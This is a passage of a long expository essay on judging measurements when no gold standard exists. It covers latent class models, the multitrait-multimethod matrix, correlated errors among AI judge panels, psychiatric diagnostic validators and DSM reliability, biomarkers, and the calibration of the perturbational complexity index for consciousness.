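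A good argument for using the method anyway is that treating the culture as a perfect standard did worse in the same simulations. It understated the specificity of the blood tests by 10 to 20 points, and none of its intervals for that specificity contained the true value. Keddie and colleagues conclude that wrongly assuming independence is still much better than wrongly assuming perfection, and they recommend allowing for shared errors even when researchers are unsure any exist. This advice is sound when everyone agrees what the tests should detect, as with an infection.

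Many researchers do not check the assumption that the tests' errors are independent. *Latent Class Models in Diagnostic Studies When There is No Reference Standard* (2014) reviewed 64 studies and found that most assumed two classes, with independent errors within each. More than a quarter reported nothing that would let a reader check the model.

### What the tests have in common

Suppose 10% of the people in a set of interviews are lying, 40% are anxious, and liars are as likely to be anxious as everyone else. Investigators use three lie tests, one based on the voice, one on sweating and one on an examiner's impression. All three respond to anxiety rather than lying. Each flags 90% of anxious people and 10% of calm people, and their errors are independent once we know who is anxious.

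Each pair of tests then has a covariance of 0.1536, and the third moment is 0.024576. Using the formulas, the investigators would conclude that 40% of the people were lying and that each lie detector had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. In fact, each test flags 42% of the liars and 42% of everyone else, so it does no better than chance.

Adding 20 more tests of the same kind would not show whether the tests detect lying or anxiety. The model would have many spare degrees of freedom and would still fit perfectly, because a two-class model with independent errors is exactly right for anxiety here. It would fit just as well if all the tests detected lying and 40% of the people lied. Latent class analysis estimates how well each test tracks whatever the tests have in common, and the investigators are the ones who call that "lying".

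Pepe and Janes make a related complaint, that the method estimates how accurately a test detects a disease that nobody has defined. In the published version of their paper, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), they ask for a clear clinical definition of the disease and biological knowledge of how each test produces its results, neither of which can come from the table of agreements.

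The model also finds two classes whether or not there are two. If there is no boundary between depression and ordinary misery, more depressed people will still tend to test positive on every questionnaire, and a two-class model will still estimate a prevalence. *AGORA* (2026), a paper on combining the ratings of AI judges, shows that when the quality being rated is continuous, more data brings the class model's estimates closer to whichever set of classes best reproduces the ratings. Those estimates can look precise even if the classes don't correspond to any division in the things rated.

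### Measuring several traits by several methods

Agreement between the lie tests would have been more informative if the investigators had also measured anxiety. Suppose they had added an anxiety questionnaire as accurate as the three tests. It would correlate at 0.63 with each lie test, exactly as the lie tests correlate with one another. That would show that the lie tests cannot distinguish lying from anxiety.

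Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this idea into a procedure. Researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and correlate every measure with every other. Different measures of the same trait should agree, which is convergent validity. For discriminant validity, they should also agree better than measures of different traits do, even when those share a method, and the traits should be related to one another in the same pattern whichever methods researchers use.

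They took one of their examples from a 1934 study of schoolchildren, in which classmates rated each child's character and the child also took a word-association test. The correlations for two of the traits are below, with each measure's reliability (its agreement with itself) in brackets.

| | Classmates: courtesy | Classmates: honesty | Word test: courtesy | Word test: honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
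| Classmates: courtesy | (0.82) | | | |
| Classmates: honesty | 0.74 | (0.80) | | |
| Word test: courtesy | 0.13 | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
| Word test: honesty | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 | (0.38) |

The two measures of honesty have a correlation of only 0.12. The word test is unreliable, but that alone would still allow a correlation of up to about 0.55. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty have a correlation of 0.74, almost as high as the reliability of either rating. The classmates were probably reporting whether they generally liked the child. Someone who looked only at their ratings might have mistaken this strong agreement for good measurement of character.

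A test can also fail because it correlates too strongly with measures of something else. Three parts of the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, on memory for faces, sense of humour and recognizing mental states, correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31. They correlated more strongly with the matching parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness, at 0.31 to 0.48. Campbell and Fiske concluded that the data did not support social intelligence as a separate trait.

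Another study used interviews and a checklist of traits to measure people's attitudes to their fathers and their bosses. In the interviews, the two attitudes had a correlation of 0.64. But attitude to the boss as measured by interview had a correlation of −0.10 with the same attitude as measured by the checklist. The agreement between the two attitudes therefore came largely from measuring both by interview, and is weak evidence for a general attitude to authority.

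The matrix can only rule out rivals that somebody thought to include. If the lie tests responded to tiredness, a questionnaire about anxiety would not reveal it. The matrix also requires sufficiently independent methods, and Campbell and Fiske accept that independence is a matter of degree. Which differences count as traits and which as methods depends on the researchers' purpose. Campbell and Fiske rearranged the same social intelligence correlations so that memory, comprehension and vocabulary became the traits, and social and abstract content became the methods. Comprehension and vocabulary then showed some validity. Despite these limits, a test that passes against several plausible rivals has better support than one that has only been shown to agree with similar tests. The same reasoning applies to proposals to calibrate tests for consciousness against one another.

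### Panels of AI judges

AI developers now face this problem on a large scale because they use language models to grade the output of other language models. Checking every grade by hand would defeat the purpose, so they often ask several AI judges and use the majority's grade. Some use the Dawid-Skene method, a 1979 latent class model that estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone.

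Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to say whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli scored them against the majority view of 100 human annotators. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, their votes carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

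independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the judges were unanimous they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

Majority voting got 72.0% of the items right, and the best single judge got 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The Dawid-Skene method did slightly worse than majority voting, at 70.7%, presumably because it treated shared errors as evidence of accuracy. It did a little better than majority voting on one of the other three datasets, but never came close to the accuracy expected from independent judges.

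Kohli's standard is the majority verdict of the annotators. On sentences that people read in different ways, nine models that depart from the majority together may share a reasonable reading rather than an error. But even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that better judges can share more of their errors. They formed ten judges from five small open-weight models, each with two styles of prompt. When choosing the better of two answers, the ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent votes. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their error correlation was 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent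 judges would have. Kohli likewise found that models from the same family were only slightly more correlated than models from different families. Choosing judges from different companies is therefore a weak safeguard against shared errors.

Judges' votes can also show a low correlation when their majority is unreliable. Hossain and colleagues created an artificial failure by reversing the correct answers on items where judges with a bias towards one position had backed the losing response, which made the majority almost always wrong on those items. As they raised the share of reversed items to 20%, the correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel appeared more independent even though its majority had become less reliable.

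Researchers have tried to avoid the independence assumption. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the dependence between judges. This is promising when there are many judges, but Albert and Dodd's warning about choosing the wrong structure still applies. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) instead identifies which accuracies are logically consistent with the judges' answers. For example, if two judges disagree on 30% of yes-or-no questions, their average accuracy cannot exceed 85%. Disagreement can therefore reveal that some judges are inaccurate, but this method cannot show that judges are accurate, however much they agree.

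Comparing two AI models raises the same difficulty as Hui and Walter's two populations, because a judge may not have the same error rates for both. When it does, the difference it reports in how often they misbehave is J times the true difference. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) therefore recommends choosing judges by J or, equivalently, by the average of sensitivity and specificity. But the error rates often differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges understate the accuracy of models stronger than themselves and overstate the accuracy of weaker ones, because they accept wrong answers that they would have given too. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes more generally that when judges evaluate AI agents, which work through tasks in many steps, their error rates can depend on the record they read, so researchers cannot assume that rates measured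 on one agent hold for another.

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that if nothing is assumed about how the judges' errors are related, any prevalence from 0% to 100% is consistent with any set of votes. The judges might produce the same mixture of votes for cases with the property as for cases without it, and then the votes carry no information about the property. Assuming that cases with the property attract at least as many positive votes as cases without it does not help, because the numbers could still be equal.

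Outside information about accuracy makes a large difference. If a judge flags a share w of the cases, and a trusted sample shows that its sensitivity is at least a and its specificity at least b, then

(w + b − 1)/b ≤ p ≤ w/a.

Test 1 in the earlier example flagged 24% of the cases. If we knew only that its sensitivity was at least 80% and its specificity at least 90%, we could conclude that prevalence was between 16% and 30%. This range is wide but holds however the errors of other tests are related. Hossain and colleagues also recommend a small trusted sample, and used about 100 labelled examples to choose between ways of combining votes.

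The trusted labels usually come from people, who may not all be judging the same thing. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one AI judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. Its scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they were not answering at random. But the experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the AI judge's scores did. Each group evidently agreed on something, but checking reliability could not show which group, if either, was measuring summary quality.

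## Judging psychiatric diagnoses by what they predict

Agreement among raters doesn't show what their ratings measure, whether the raters are psychiatrists or crowdworkers. Psychiatrists have therefore looked for evidence outside the diagnosis, which they call validators, such as how a patient fares years later or which illnesses run in the family. If a diagnosis identifies something real, it should predict validators that nobody used in making it.

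### Robins and Guze's programme

Eli Robins and Samuel Guze, psychiatrists at Washington University in St. Louis, set out this approach in 1970 in *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness*. Diagnosis had long been haphazard. *On Validators for Psychiatric Categories* (Solomon, 2022) cites a 1949 study that found only about 20% agreement among clinicians. Psychiatrists also couldn't check their diagnoses at autopsy, as other doctors did. Ghaemi and Ruffalo write in Psychiatric Times' *Diagnostic Validators and the Question of What Really Exists* that earlier researchers who tried this found no abnormalities behind the psychiatric syndromes.

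The method has five parts. Clinical description records the symptoms, the kind of people who have them and the events that typically set them off. Delimitation excludes patients who may have a different disorder. These two steps define the group, so most of the independent testing comes from the other three. Laboratory studies test for a physical or psychological finding that these patients share and others lack. Follow-up studies check whether patients still have the same illness years later and whether they have similar outcomes. If many turn out to have a different disorder, the original group was probably a mixture. Family studies check whether close relatives have the same disorder unusually often, rather than more mental illness of every kind.

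Robins and Guze applied the method to schizophrenia. Some patients with that diagnosis recovered well, and it was unclear whether they had a mild form of the illness or a different one. If it was a mild form, their relatives should have had schizophrenia about as often as the relatives of other patients with schizophrenia. But in two family studies that Robins and Guze cited, schizophrenia was much more common among the relatives of patients with a poor prognosis, and mood disorders were more common among the relatives of those with a good one. Robins and Guze concluded that "good prognosis schizophrenia" was a separate illness. The DSM-III, the 1980 edition of the American psychiatric manual, accordingly distinguished schizophrenia from schizophreniform disorder.

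The family data are stronger evidence than the outcome data, because patients sorted by signs of a good outlook should be expected to fare differently. The relatives' illnesses are an independent test, provided that the clinicians did not use family history to sort the patients. But some patients with a poor prognosis did well, and some relatives had a disorder other than the one predicted. Robins and Guze thought that better criteria would remove these exceptions. They did not consider that there might be no sharp boundary between the two groups, in which case no criteria could separate them cleanly.

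### Agreement between clinicians

A diagnosis is reliable if two clinicians who examine the same patient reach the same conclusion. Raw agreement exaggerates reliability, because clinicians will sometimes agree by luck. The kappa statistic corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Regier and colleagues (2013), in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, measured agreement between clinicians at 11 academic centres using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, in their usual way and without knowing any earlier diagnosis. At the Houston centre, they diagnosed major depression in 36% of patients. If they had given that diagnosis at random, at the same rate, they would have agreed on 0.36² + 0.64², or 54%, of patients. Kappa was 0.25,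 which implies that they agreed on about 65%, a quarter of the way from 54% to 100%. When one clinician diagnosed major depression, the other did so only about 52% of the time. For post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) at the same centre, kappa was 0.69 and this figure was 82%.

| Diagnosis in adults | Pooled kappa (95% interval) | Lowest and highest centre |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 0.78 (0.68 to 0.88) | 0.75, 0.80 |
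| PTSD | 0.67 (0.59 to 0.75) | 0.63, 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 (0.45 to 0.67) | 0.27, 0.73 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 (0.43 to 0.66) | 0.34, 0.75 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 (0.34 to 0.59) | 0.39, 0.50 |
| Major depression | 0.28 (0.20 to 0.35) | 0.13, 0.42 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 (0.02 to 0.36) | one centre only |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder | 0.00 (−0.10 to 0.09) | −0.04, 0.19 |

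Regier and colleagues called kappa values from 0.40 to 0.59 "good" and those from 0.20 to 0.39 "questionable". *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a letter written before the results came out, had objected to such lenient labels. It pointed out that researchers studying children's skin lesions had described a kappa of 0.39 to 0.43 as "poor".

DSM-5 kept the earlier criteria for depression, so the low figure does not mean that the new manual had made the diagnosis worse. Some earlier trials had both clinicians rate the same videotaped interview, and earlier trials often excluded patients with unclear or multiple problems. The DSM-5 trials did not screen out such patients. One clinician might diagnose PTSD, depression and an anxiety disorder where another would diagnose only PTSD.

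Poor reliability limits how well a diagnosis can predict anything. If clinicians' errors are independent of each other and of the outcome, the correlation between one clinician's diagnosis and any outcome cannot exceed the square root of kappa. For depression, with a kappa of 0.28, the limit is about 0.53. A diagnosis may therefore do poorly on a validator because clinicians were careless or the condition is hard to diagnose, rather than because the category is bad.

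A diagnosis can be highly reliable and still predict little. Suppose that a manual listed a disorder of being born on a Tuesday. Clinicians with access to birth certificates would agree perfectly, for a kappa of 1. The diagnosis would also be perfectly stable, because birth dates don't change, and the DSM now treats diagnostic stability as a high-priority validator. But we could not use it to predict the patients' future health, which drugs would help them or anything about their relatives.

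According to Ghaemi and Ruffalo, the Washington University group insisted during the planning of DSM-III that reliability without validity was meaningless. Robert Spitzer, who led the revision, replied that nobody could test validity until clinicians applied the diagnoses consistently. Both were right, but Spitzer's argument makes reliability only a first step toward testing validity.

### What the validators showed

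Psychiatrists have since collected a great deal of evidence on the validators, and some of it supports the diagnoses. Solomon reports that when one identical twin has schizophrenia, the other also has it in about 50% of cases, compared with about 5% for fraternal twins. Schizophrenia usually lasts for life, while bipolar disorder typically comes and goes, and patients rarely move from one diagnosis to the other.

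Other results were less specific than Robins and Guze had hoped. Genes that raise the risk of schizophrenia also raise the risk of bipolar disorder and autism. Lithium for bipolar disorder and exposure therapy for phobias are fairly specific, but most treatments are not. SSRI antidepressants help some people with depression, anxiety, social phobia or bulimia, so a good response does little to show which of these a patient has. Many patients also do not fit any category well. Solomon cites an estimate that about half of outpatient diagnoses do not meet the explicit criteria for a specific disorder.

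These findings are weaker evidence against the diagnoses than they may seem, because distinct mental disorders could share risks and treatments, as distinct physical illnesses do. Smoking causes both lung cancer and heart disease, and steroids relieve both asthma and arthritis, but nobody concludes that either pair is a single illness. Still, genes and treatments specific to each diagnosis would have been strong evidence for the categories, and researchers mostly failed to find them.

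Looking for natural boundaries is a more direct test. Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, say researchers should look for a "zone of rarity". If depression is separate from ordinary misery, many people should have few symptoms and many should have a lot, with relatively few in between. Some intermediate cases would not rule out a boundary. Some people have chromosomes intermediate between the typical male and female patterns, but they are uncommon, so the two sexes remain distinct categories.

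Most attempts to find such gaps between related psychiatric syndromes had failed. Small changes in the definition of depression also greatly changed how many people met it, as we would expect if many people had symptoms close to the cutoff. But Kendell and Jablensky stressed that few researchers had done the right kind of study, so the absence of boundaries had not been established either. Some statistical analyses had separated schizophrenia from other syndromes.

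The older validators cannot replace this test. A diagnosis of "tallness" for anyone over 185 cm would pass the follow-up, family and laboratory tests, since adults would keep it for life, it would run in families, and X-rays would show unusually long bones. Clinicians with a tape measure would also agree on it. Yet no natural boundary separates people of 184 cm from people of 186 cm. Passing these tests would show that the diagnosis tracks something real, height, but not that tall people are a separate kind.

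### Validity and utility

Kendell and Jablensky therefore proposed to separate the question of whether a diagnosis is valid from the question of whether it is useful. They would call a diagnosis defined by its symptoms valid only if a zone of rarity separates it from its neighbours and from normality. A diagnosis defined by something more basic, such as the extra chromosome in Down's syndrome, is valid if that feature clearly distinguishes it from similar conditions. On this view, a category is either valid or not, regardless of how people use it.

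A diagnosis has utility if it gives substantial information about the patient's likely future or response to treatment, or suggests testable ideas about causes. Kendell and Jablensky thought that most psychiatric diagnoses had not been shown to be valid, but that many were invaluable. Utility is a matter of degree and depends on the user. A diagnosis of schizophrenia may be indispensable on a hospital ward but of little use to a geneticist, who might do better with a broader category that includes milder, related conditions.

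Kendell and Jablensky's standard for validity is demanding. High blood pressure has no natural boundary either, and doctors set the threshold where treatment becomes worthwhile. They accept this comparison with psychiatric disorders. Depression could likewise be a real and harmful condition whose lower limit is a convention.

Ghaemi and Ruffalo object to settling for utility. They defend the classic validators and think that schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder and borderline personality disorder pass them reasonably well, while many other diagnoses do not. They point out that psychiatrists found it useful for much of the twentieth century to regard homosexuality as a mental illness. This example shows that a category can be convenient for a profession and still be a mistake, but it is less effective against Kendell and Jablensky, whose definition of utility requires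 information about outcomes or causes.

### Validators that disagree

The psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler expanded the list of validators in 1980, and the committee that oversees the DSM now uses eleven. Six have high priority: family patterns, biological markers, the degree of impairment, diagnostic stability, the course of the illness and response to treatment. Solomon found no published justification for choosing these six or statement of how much more they should count than the other five.

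The weights matter because the validators often support different conclusions. The course of illness and the stability of the diagnoses suggest that schizophrenia and bipolar disorder are separate, but their shared genetic risk suggests that they are at least partly the same. For schizotypal personality disorder, a condition related to schizophrenia, family studies support a narrower definition than symptoms do. A committee that gave most weight to genetics could draw different boundaries from one that gave most weight to prognosis, even if both read the evidence correctly.

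In 2021 Solomon and Kendler considered several ways to combine the validators. Committees can weigh the evidence informally, rank some kinds above others or use a formal rule. They can also accept that the evidence does not decide the question, or consider values such as the harm a label might cause. Solomon notes that a formal rule would make decisions more consistent, but that the choice of rule is partly conventional and different rules can lead to different decisions.

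Zautra (2024) argues in *Psychiatry's New Validity Crisis* that there is a more basic problem, because researchers no longer agree on what they are trying to validate. He calls this disparate validation. In the DSM, depression is a syndrome, which researchers judge by the validators. A rival system called HiTOP replaces the syndrome with a position on continuous dimensions. Researchers derive these dimensions from correlations among symptoms and judge them partly by statistical fit. In the network approach, depression consists of symptoms that cause one another, as when insomnia leads to fatigue, and an underlying condition isn't required. The Research Domain Criteria, a framework from the US National Institute of Mental Health, organize research around biological and psychological processes. A finding that counts as validation in one programme may be irrelevant in another.

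Zautra recommends comparing psychiatric diagnoses by utility, particularly how well they predict the course of illness and the response to treatment. The psychiatrist Awais Aftab largely agrees in *Psychiatric Diagnosis and the Endgame of Validity*. He defends current diagnoses modestly, arguing that their symptoms are not arbitrary and that they have some predictive value, even though they do not correspond to distinct disease mechanisms. That seems the best reading of the evidence, and it means that the case for a diagnosis depends heavily on how well it predicts these outcomes.

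### Biomarkers and the labels they learn from

Even blood tests and brain scans usually depend on clinicians' opinions, because researchers develop them by looking for differences between people with and without a DSM diagnosis, then score them against the same kind of diagnosis. If a test corrected a clinician's mistake, the correction would be counted as an error.

Random and consistent errors in diagnostic labels have different effects. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, a computer model trained on enough patients could still learn the true pattern and be right about people whose labels are wrong, but its apparent accuracy would be only 80%. If clinicians regularly mistake an underactive thyroid for depression, the model will learn to make the same mistake, and its score will rise as a result. Adding more patients labelled in the same way would only reinforce the error.

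The dexamethasone suppression test is the best-known example of a promising biomarker that disappointed. Dexamethasone is a synthetic steroid that normally reduces the body's production of the stress hormone cortisol for about a day, but in some severely depressed patients cortisol stays high. In 1981 Bernard Carroll and colleagues reported on 438 people who took a dose late in the evening and gave blood the next day. The test was positive in 67% of patients with melancholia, a severe form of depression, and negative in 96% of the others.

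Psychiatrists adopted the test quickly, but it performed worse as they tried it on a wider range of patients. In 1987 an American Psychiatric Association task force put its sensitivity at 40% to 50% for major depression and 60% to 70% for very severe or psychotic cases. More than 90% of healthy people still tested negative, but the test was much worse at distinguishing depression from other psychiatric conditions. Weight loss, alcohol withdrawal and physical illness could also produce a positive result.

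This decline has two possible explanations. The test may respond to severe physical stress, which is common in melancholia but not specific to it. Or it may detect melancholia well but have scored poorly because researchers judged it against "major depression", a much broader category. Carroll and others favoured the second explanation. The other causes of positive results support the first, but the sensitivity figures alone fit both, because they measure only how often the test and the diagnosis agree.

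Checking the test against patients' later health avoids this problem. In 1993 Ribeiro and colleagues pooled studies that had done so. The result before treatment did not predict who would respond to antidepressants, but patients whose cortisol remained abnormal after treatment were more likely to relapse. The test therefore had some value for prognosis, although it had failed as a diagnostic test.

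Modern methods have not solved the problem. In 2024 Nils Winter and colleagues used several kinds of brain scan and genetic data to compare 856 patients with major depression and 945 healthy people. They trained about four million machine-learning models to tell the two groups apart. Average accuracy ranged from 48% to 62% depending on the kind of data, where guessing would give about 50%. Unreliable labels are probably not the whole explanation, since it is easier to tell patients from healthy volunteers than to distinguish among a clinic's patients. Depression may have no common signature in these data, or it may be several conditions with different signatures.

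Researchers can also group patients by biology first and then look for external differences. In 2016 Brett Clementz and colleagues studied 711 people with schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder or bipolar disorder with psychosis. They measured cognition, eye movements and the brain's electrical response to sounds, and used these results to sort the patients into three "biotypes". Each biotype contained patients with all three diagnoses. The biotypes also differed in social functioning, brain structure and the test results of patients' relatives, which the researchers had not used for sorting. When the researchers grouped the same patients by DSM diagnosis, the groups differed mainly in severity.

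This design is better than training a model to reproduce diagnoses, because the biotypes could have failed the external checks. But the checks are not fully independent of the measures used to define the biotypes. People who do badly on cognitive tests tend to have more trouble at work, whatever the cause, and if scores on the measures run in families, the biotypes will too. Grouping methods can also divide a continuous range into clusters, as they could with height. The study also still used DSM diagnoses to select participants.

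### The next manual

The American Psychiatric Association published its plans for the next DSM in January 2026. *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) proposes a four-part assessment covering biomarkers, life circumstances, diagnoses, and symptoms that cut across diagnoses. The manual would be a "living document" online, according to the public radio station WBHM (2026), and the association has not set a strict timeline.

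The section for biomarkers would be nearly empty at first. In 2013 David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, said of biomarkers in *Statement by David Kupfer, MD*, "We're still waiting." A psychiatrist who served on the new manual's strategic committee wrote in Nautilus' *I'm Part of the Team Writing the Next Bible of Psychiatry* (2026) that no psychiatric condition except Alzheimer's disease has a scientifically valid biomarker. Pathologists can see the characteristic proteins of Alzheimer's in the brain after death, so researchers could check a blood test against something other than the clinical diagnosis.

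Aftab describes the current candidates in *The Future DSM* (Psychiatric Times, 2026). About 27% of patients with depression have high levels of C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation, and may do better on certain other antidepressants than on SSRIs. About 25%, possibly overlapping with the first group, show reduced activity in brain regions involved in cognitive control. They reportedly respond poorly to SSRIs but benefit from cognitive behaviour therapy or magnetic stimulation of the brain. People in the top tenth for genetic risk of schizophrenia have 2.3 times the usual odds of the diagnosis. If 1% of people develop schizophrenia, their risk is only about 2.3%, so nearly everyone flagged would never develop it.

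Kendler argued in *DSM Issues* (2014) that a biological test should be added to the manual on the same terms as a symptom, if it makes diagnoses more reliable or more valid. The DSM-5 criteria for narcolepsy already include low levels of hypocretin, a brain chemical that promotes wakefulness. Kendler's rule is sensible for individual tests, and it fits his wider proposal to improve diagnoses by repeated small corrections. But if validity means agreement with existing diagnoses, the rule will favour tests that repeat the mistakes in those diagnoses.

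*Future DSM Repeats Past Mistakes* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) argues that the planners largely overlook whether the diagnoses are valid. Aftab suggests that the manual should at least state how much evidence supports each one. In drug research, Kuntz (2026) reports in *ACNP Position Paper Lays Out Roadmap for Biomarker-Guided Psychiatric Drug Trials* that a task force of academics, companies and government scientists now sees validating biomarkers, rather than discovering them, as the main obstacle. The task force recommends checking candidate biomarkers in existing datasets before starting expensive trials, and sharing negative results.

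### When a prediction is circular

Many of these candidates are supposed to predict how patients will respond to treatment. Whether a correct prediction is good evidence depends on how the outcome comes about and who records it.

The definition of a disorder may already include the outcome it is meant to predict. Kendell and Jablensky note that the DSM-IV definition of schizophrenia predicts outcome well largely because it requires some chronicity. Patients must have been ill for at least six months, so those who recover quickly never receive the diagnosis.

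The person recording the outcome may also know the diagnosis. A psychiatrist who reads "schizophrenia" in a patient's file may be more inclined to diagnose it again, which makes the diagnosis look stable. Guze, Cloninger and colleagues (1983), in *A Follow-up and Family Study of Schizophrenia*, started with 500 patients at a psychiatric clinic and guarded against this by carrying out both the follow-up and the study of relatives "blind". Patients who had met the criteria for schizophrenia were highly likely to meet them again years later. This is much better evidence of stability than repeated diagnoses in the same file.

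Blinding does not help if the diagnosis changes the outcome. Suppose clinicians choose 100 of 200 patients at random and diagnose them with schizophrenia. Those 100 take sedating drugs for years, and their doctors advise them to give up work. Five years later, 50 of them are unemployed, compared with 30 of the others. The diagnosis has predicted unemployment although it reflected no existing difference between the patients, and a blinded assessor would have counted the same numbers. Treatment can also hide a real difference. Suppose an untreated illness would cause 60% of patients to relapse, compared with 20% of people without it. If a drug given only to the diagnosed patients reduces their rate to 20%, the diagnosis will not seem to predict relapse.

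Family studies largely avoid this problem, since a patient's diagnosis has little effect on whether a grandparent was ill. A new biomarker has another advantage over an established diagnosis, which clinicians know when they treat the patient. Researchers can measure the biomarker and seal the result until the outcome is known, much as Lykken proposed for the polygraph, so that it cannot influence treatment.

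When a claim is about treatment, researchers can assign treatment at random. To test the proposed cognitive form of depression, they could give half of the patients with the brain pattern SSRIs and the other half cognitive behaviour therapy, and do the same for patients without the pattern. Assessors who knew neither the scan result nor the treatment would rate recovery. If therapy had a clear advantage only among patients with the brain pattern, the scan would have predicted a difference that neither the diagnosis nor the doctors' expectations had caused. A simple measure of severity might predict the same difference, so the researchers should test that too. Even if the scan predicted it better, the pattern might still be one end of a continuous range rather than a separate illness, but doctors would know which treatment to offer.

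## Calibrating a consciousness test on people who can report

Consciousness researchers can start with people whose condition almost nobody questions, which psychiatrists can rarely do. A healthy adult who is awake and describing a picture is conscious. Someone who wakes from deep sleep and says that nothing was going through their mind was probably unconscious before waking. Researchers can test such people to find the score that separates the two conditions, then use that score as the threshold for patients who cannot report anything.

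The best-developed test of this kind is the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which Casali and colleagues (2013) introduced in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*. It is based on the idea that conscious brain activity is both integrated, meaning that distant areas affect one another, and differentiated, meaning that they do not all do the same thing. The test measures both properties at once and does not require the patient to hear, understand or do anything.

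### From a magnetic pulse to a number

A coil held against the head delivers a brief magnetic pulse that activates the cortex beneath it. About 60 electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity over the next 300 milliseconds. Researchers repeat the pulse 150 times or more and average the recordings, which removes most of the activity unrelated to the pulse. They also play noise through earphones to mask the coil's click, because the brain would respond to that sound too.

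Researchers use the averaged recording to estimate the electrical currents at many points across the cortex. A statistical test then identifies where and when the pulse had a significant effect. The result is a matrix with a row for each point and a column for each moment. An entry is 1 if the pulse produced significant activity at that point and moment, and 0 otherwise.

The next step is to compress the matrix with the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, which reads through the digits and starts a new piece whenever it reaches a sequence that has not occurred before. More pieces mean a more complex response. The repetitive string 0101010101010101 breaks into three pieces (0, 1 and the rest), while the irregular string 0001101001000101 breaks into six.

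The count also depends on the size of the matrix and the share of 1s in it, so the last step corrects for both:

PCI = c·log₂(L) / (L·H), where H = −q·log₂(q) − (1 − q)·log₂(1 − q).

Here c is the number of pieces, L the number of entries and q the share of entries that are 1. A large random matrix with the same share of 1s would score about 1. Researchers set the score to 0 if about 1% of the entries or fewer are significant, since that could happen by chance.

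A score can be low because the activity stays near the coil or because it spreads widely but is the same everywhere. Casali and colleagues found both patterns in one volunteer. A pulse during wakefulness set off a varied sequence of activity in many areas, which scored 0.51. In deep sleep, the same pulse produced a brief local response, and a stronger pulse produced a large, uniform wave. Both sleep responses scored below 0.25.

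### The benchmark

In the 2013 study, 32 healthy people scored between 0.44 and 0.67 when awake. Twenty-four of them were also tested in deep sleep or under an anaesthetic (midazolam, propofol or xenon), and scored between 0.12 and 0.31. But the researchers counted the anaesthetised volunteers as unconscious because they did not respond to mild shaking, so a detector of responsiveness would have done equally well. The only case that distinguished consciousness from responsiveness was a volunteer who scored 0.46 in REM sleep and reported a dream on waking.

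In *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) built a better benchmark from 150 people, some healthy and some with brain injuries but able to communicate. They based the labels on what people reported, either at the time or after waking. The table below shows the conditions and the results that detectors of two other properties would have given.

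| Condition | Report | Label | Detector of responsiveness | Detector of memory formation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | Immediate | Conscious | Yes | Yes |
| Dreaming | After waking | Conscious | No | Yes |
| Ketamine anaesthesia | After waking | Conscious | No | Yes |
| Deep sleep | None | Unconscious | No | No |
| Propofol, midazolam or xenon | None | Unconscious | No | No |

A cutoff of 0.31 classified all 150 people correctly. The benchmark's main strength is that it rules out a detector of responsiveness, since dreamers and people under ketamine do not respond. However, it does not rule out a detector of whether the brain was storing memories, because someone who had an experience under midazolam, a drug that impairs memory, and then forgot it would count as unconscious. (Anaesthesia monitors have the same problem, since some patients respond during surgery and remember nothing.)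 It would help to test people who are awake and talking on a low dose of midazolam but will remember none of it. High scores would show that the index is not a memory detector.

The researchers also got the perfect score on the same data they used to choose the cutoff. That usually exaggerates accuracy, but here the effect is probably small because they fitted only one number. If researchers set a cutoff at the highest score among n unconscious people, the next unconscious person from the same population has a 1 in n + 1 chance of exceeding it. For the 24 unconscious volunteers from 2013, whose highest score was also 0.31, that chance would be 4%. This estimate applies only to people from the same population, such as healthy volunteers in deep sleep.

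### Applying the cutoff to patients

Casarotto and colleagues then tested 81 patients who could not communicate. Of these, 38 were in a minimally conscious state, showing limited but purposeful behaviour, such as sometimes following a command. Thirty-six of them (94.7%) scored above the cutoff. The other 43 patients were in a vegetative state, which neurologists now often call unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. Thirteen of them scored 0, 21 scored low and nine scored in the conscious range.

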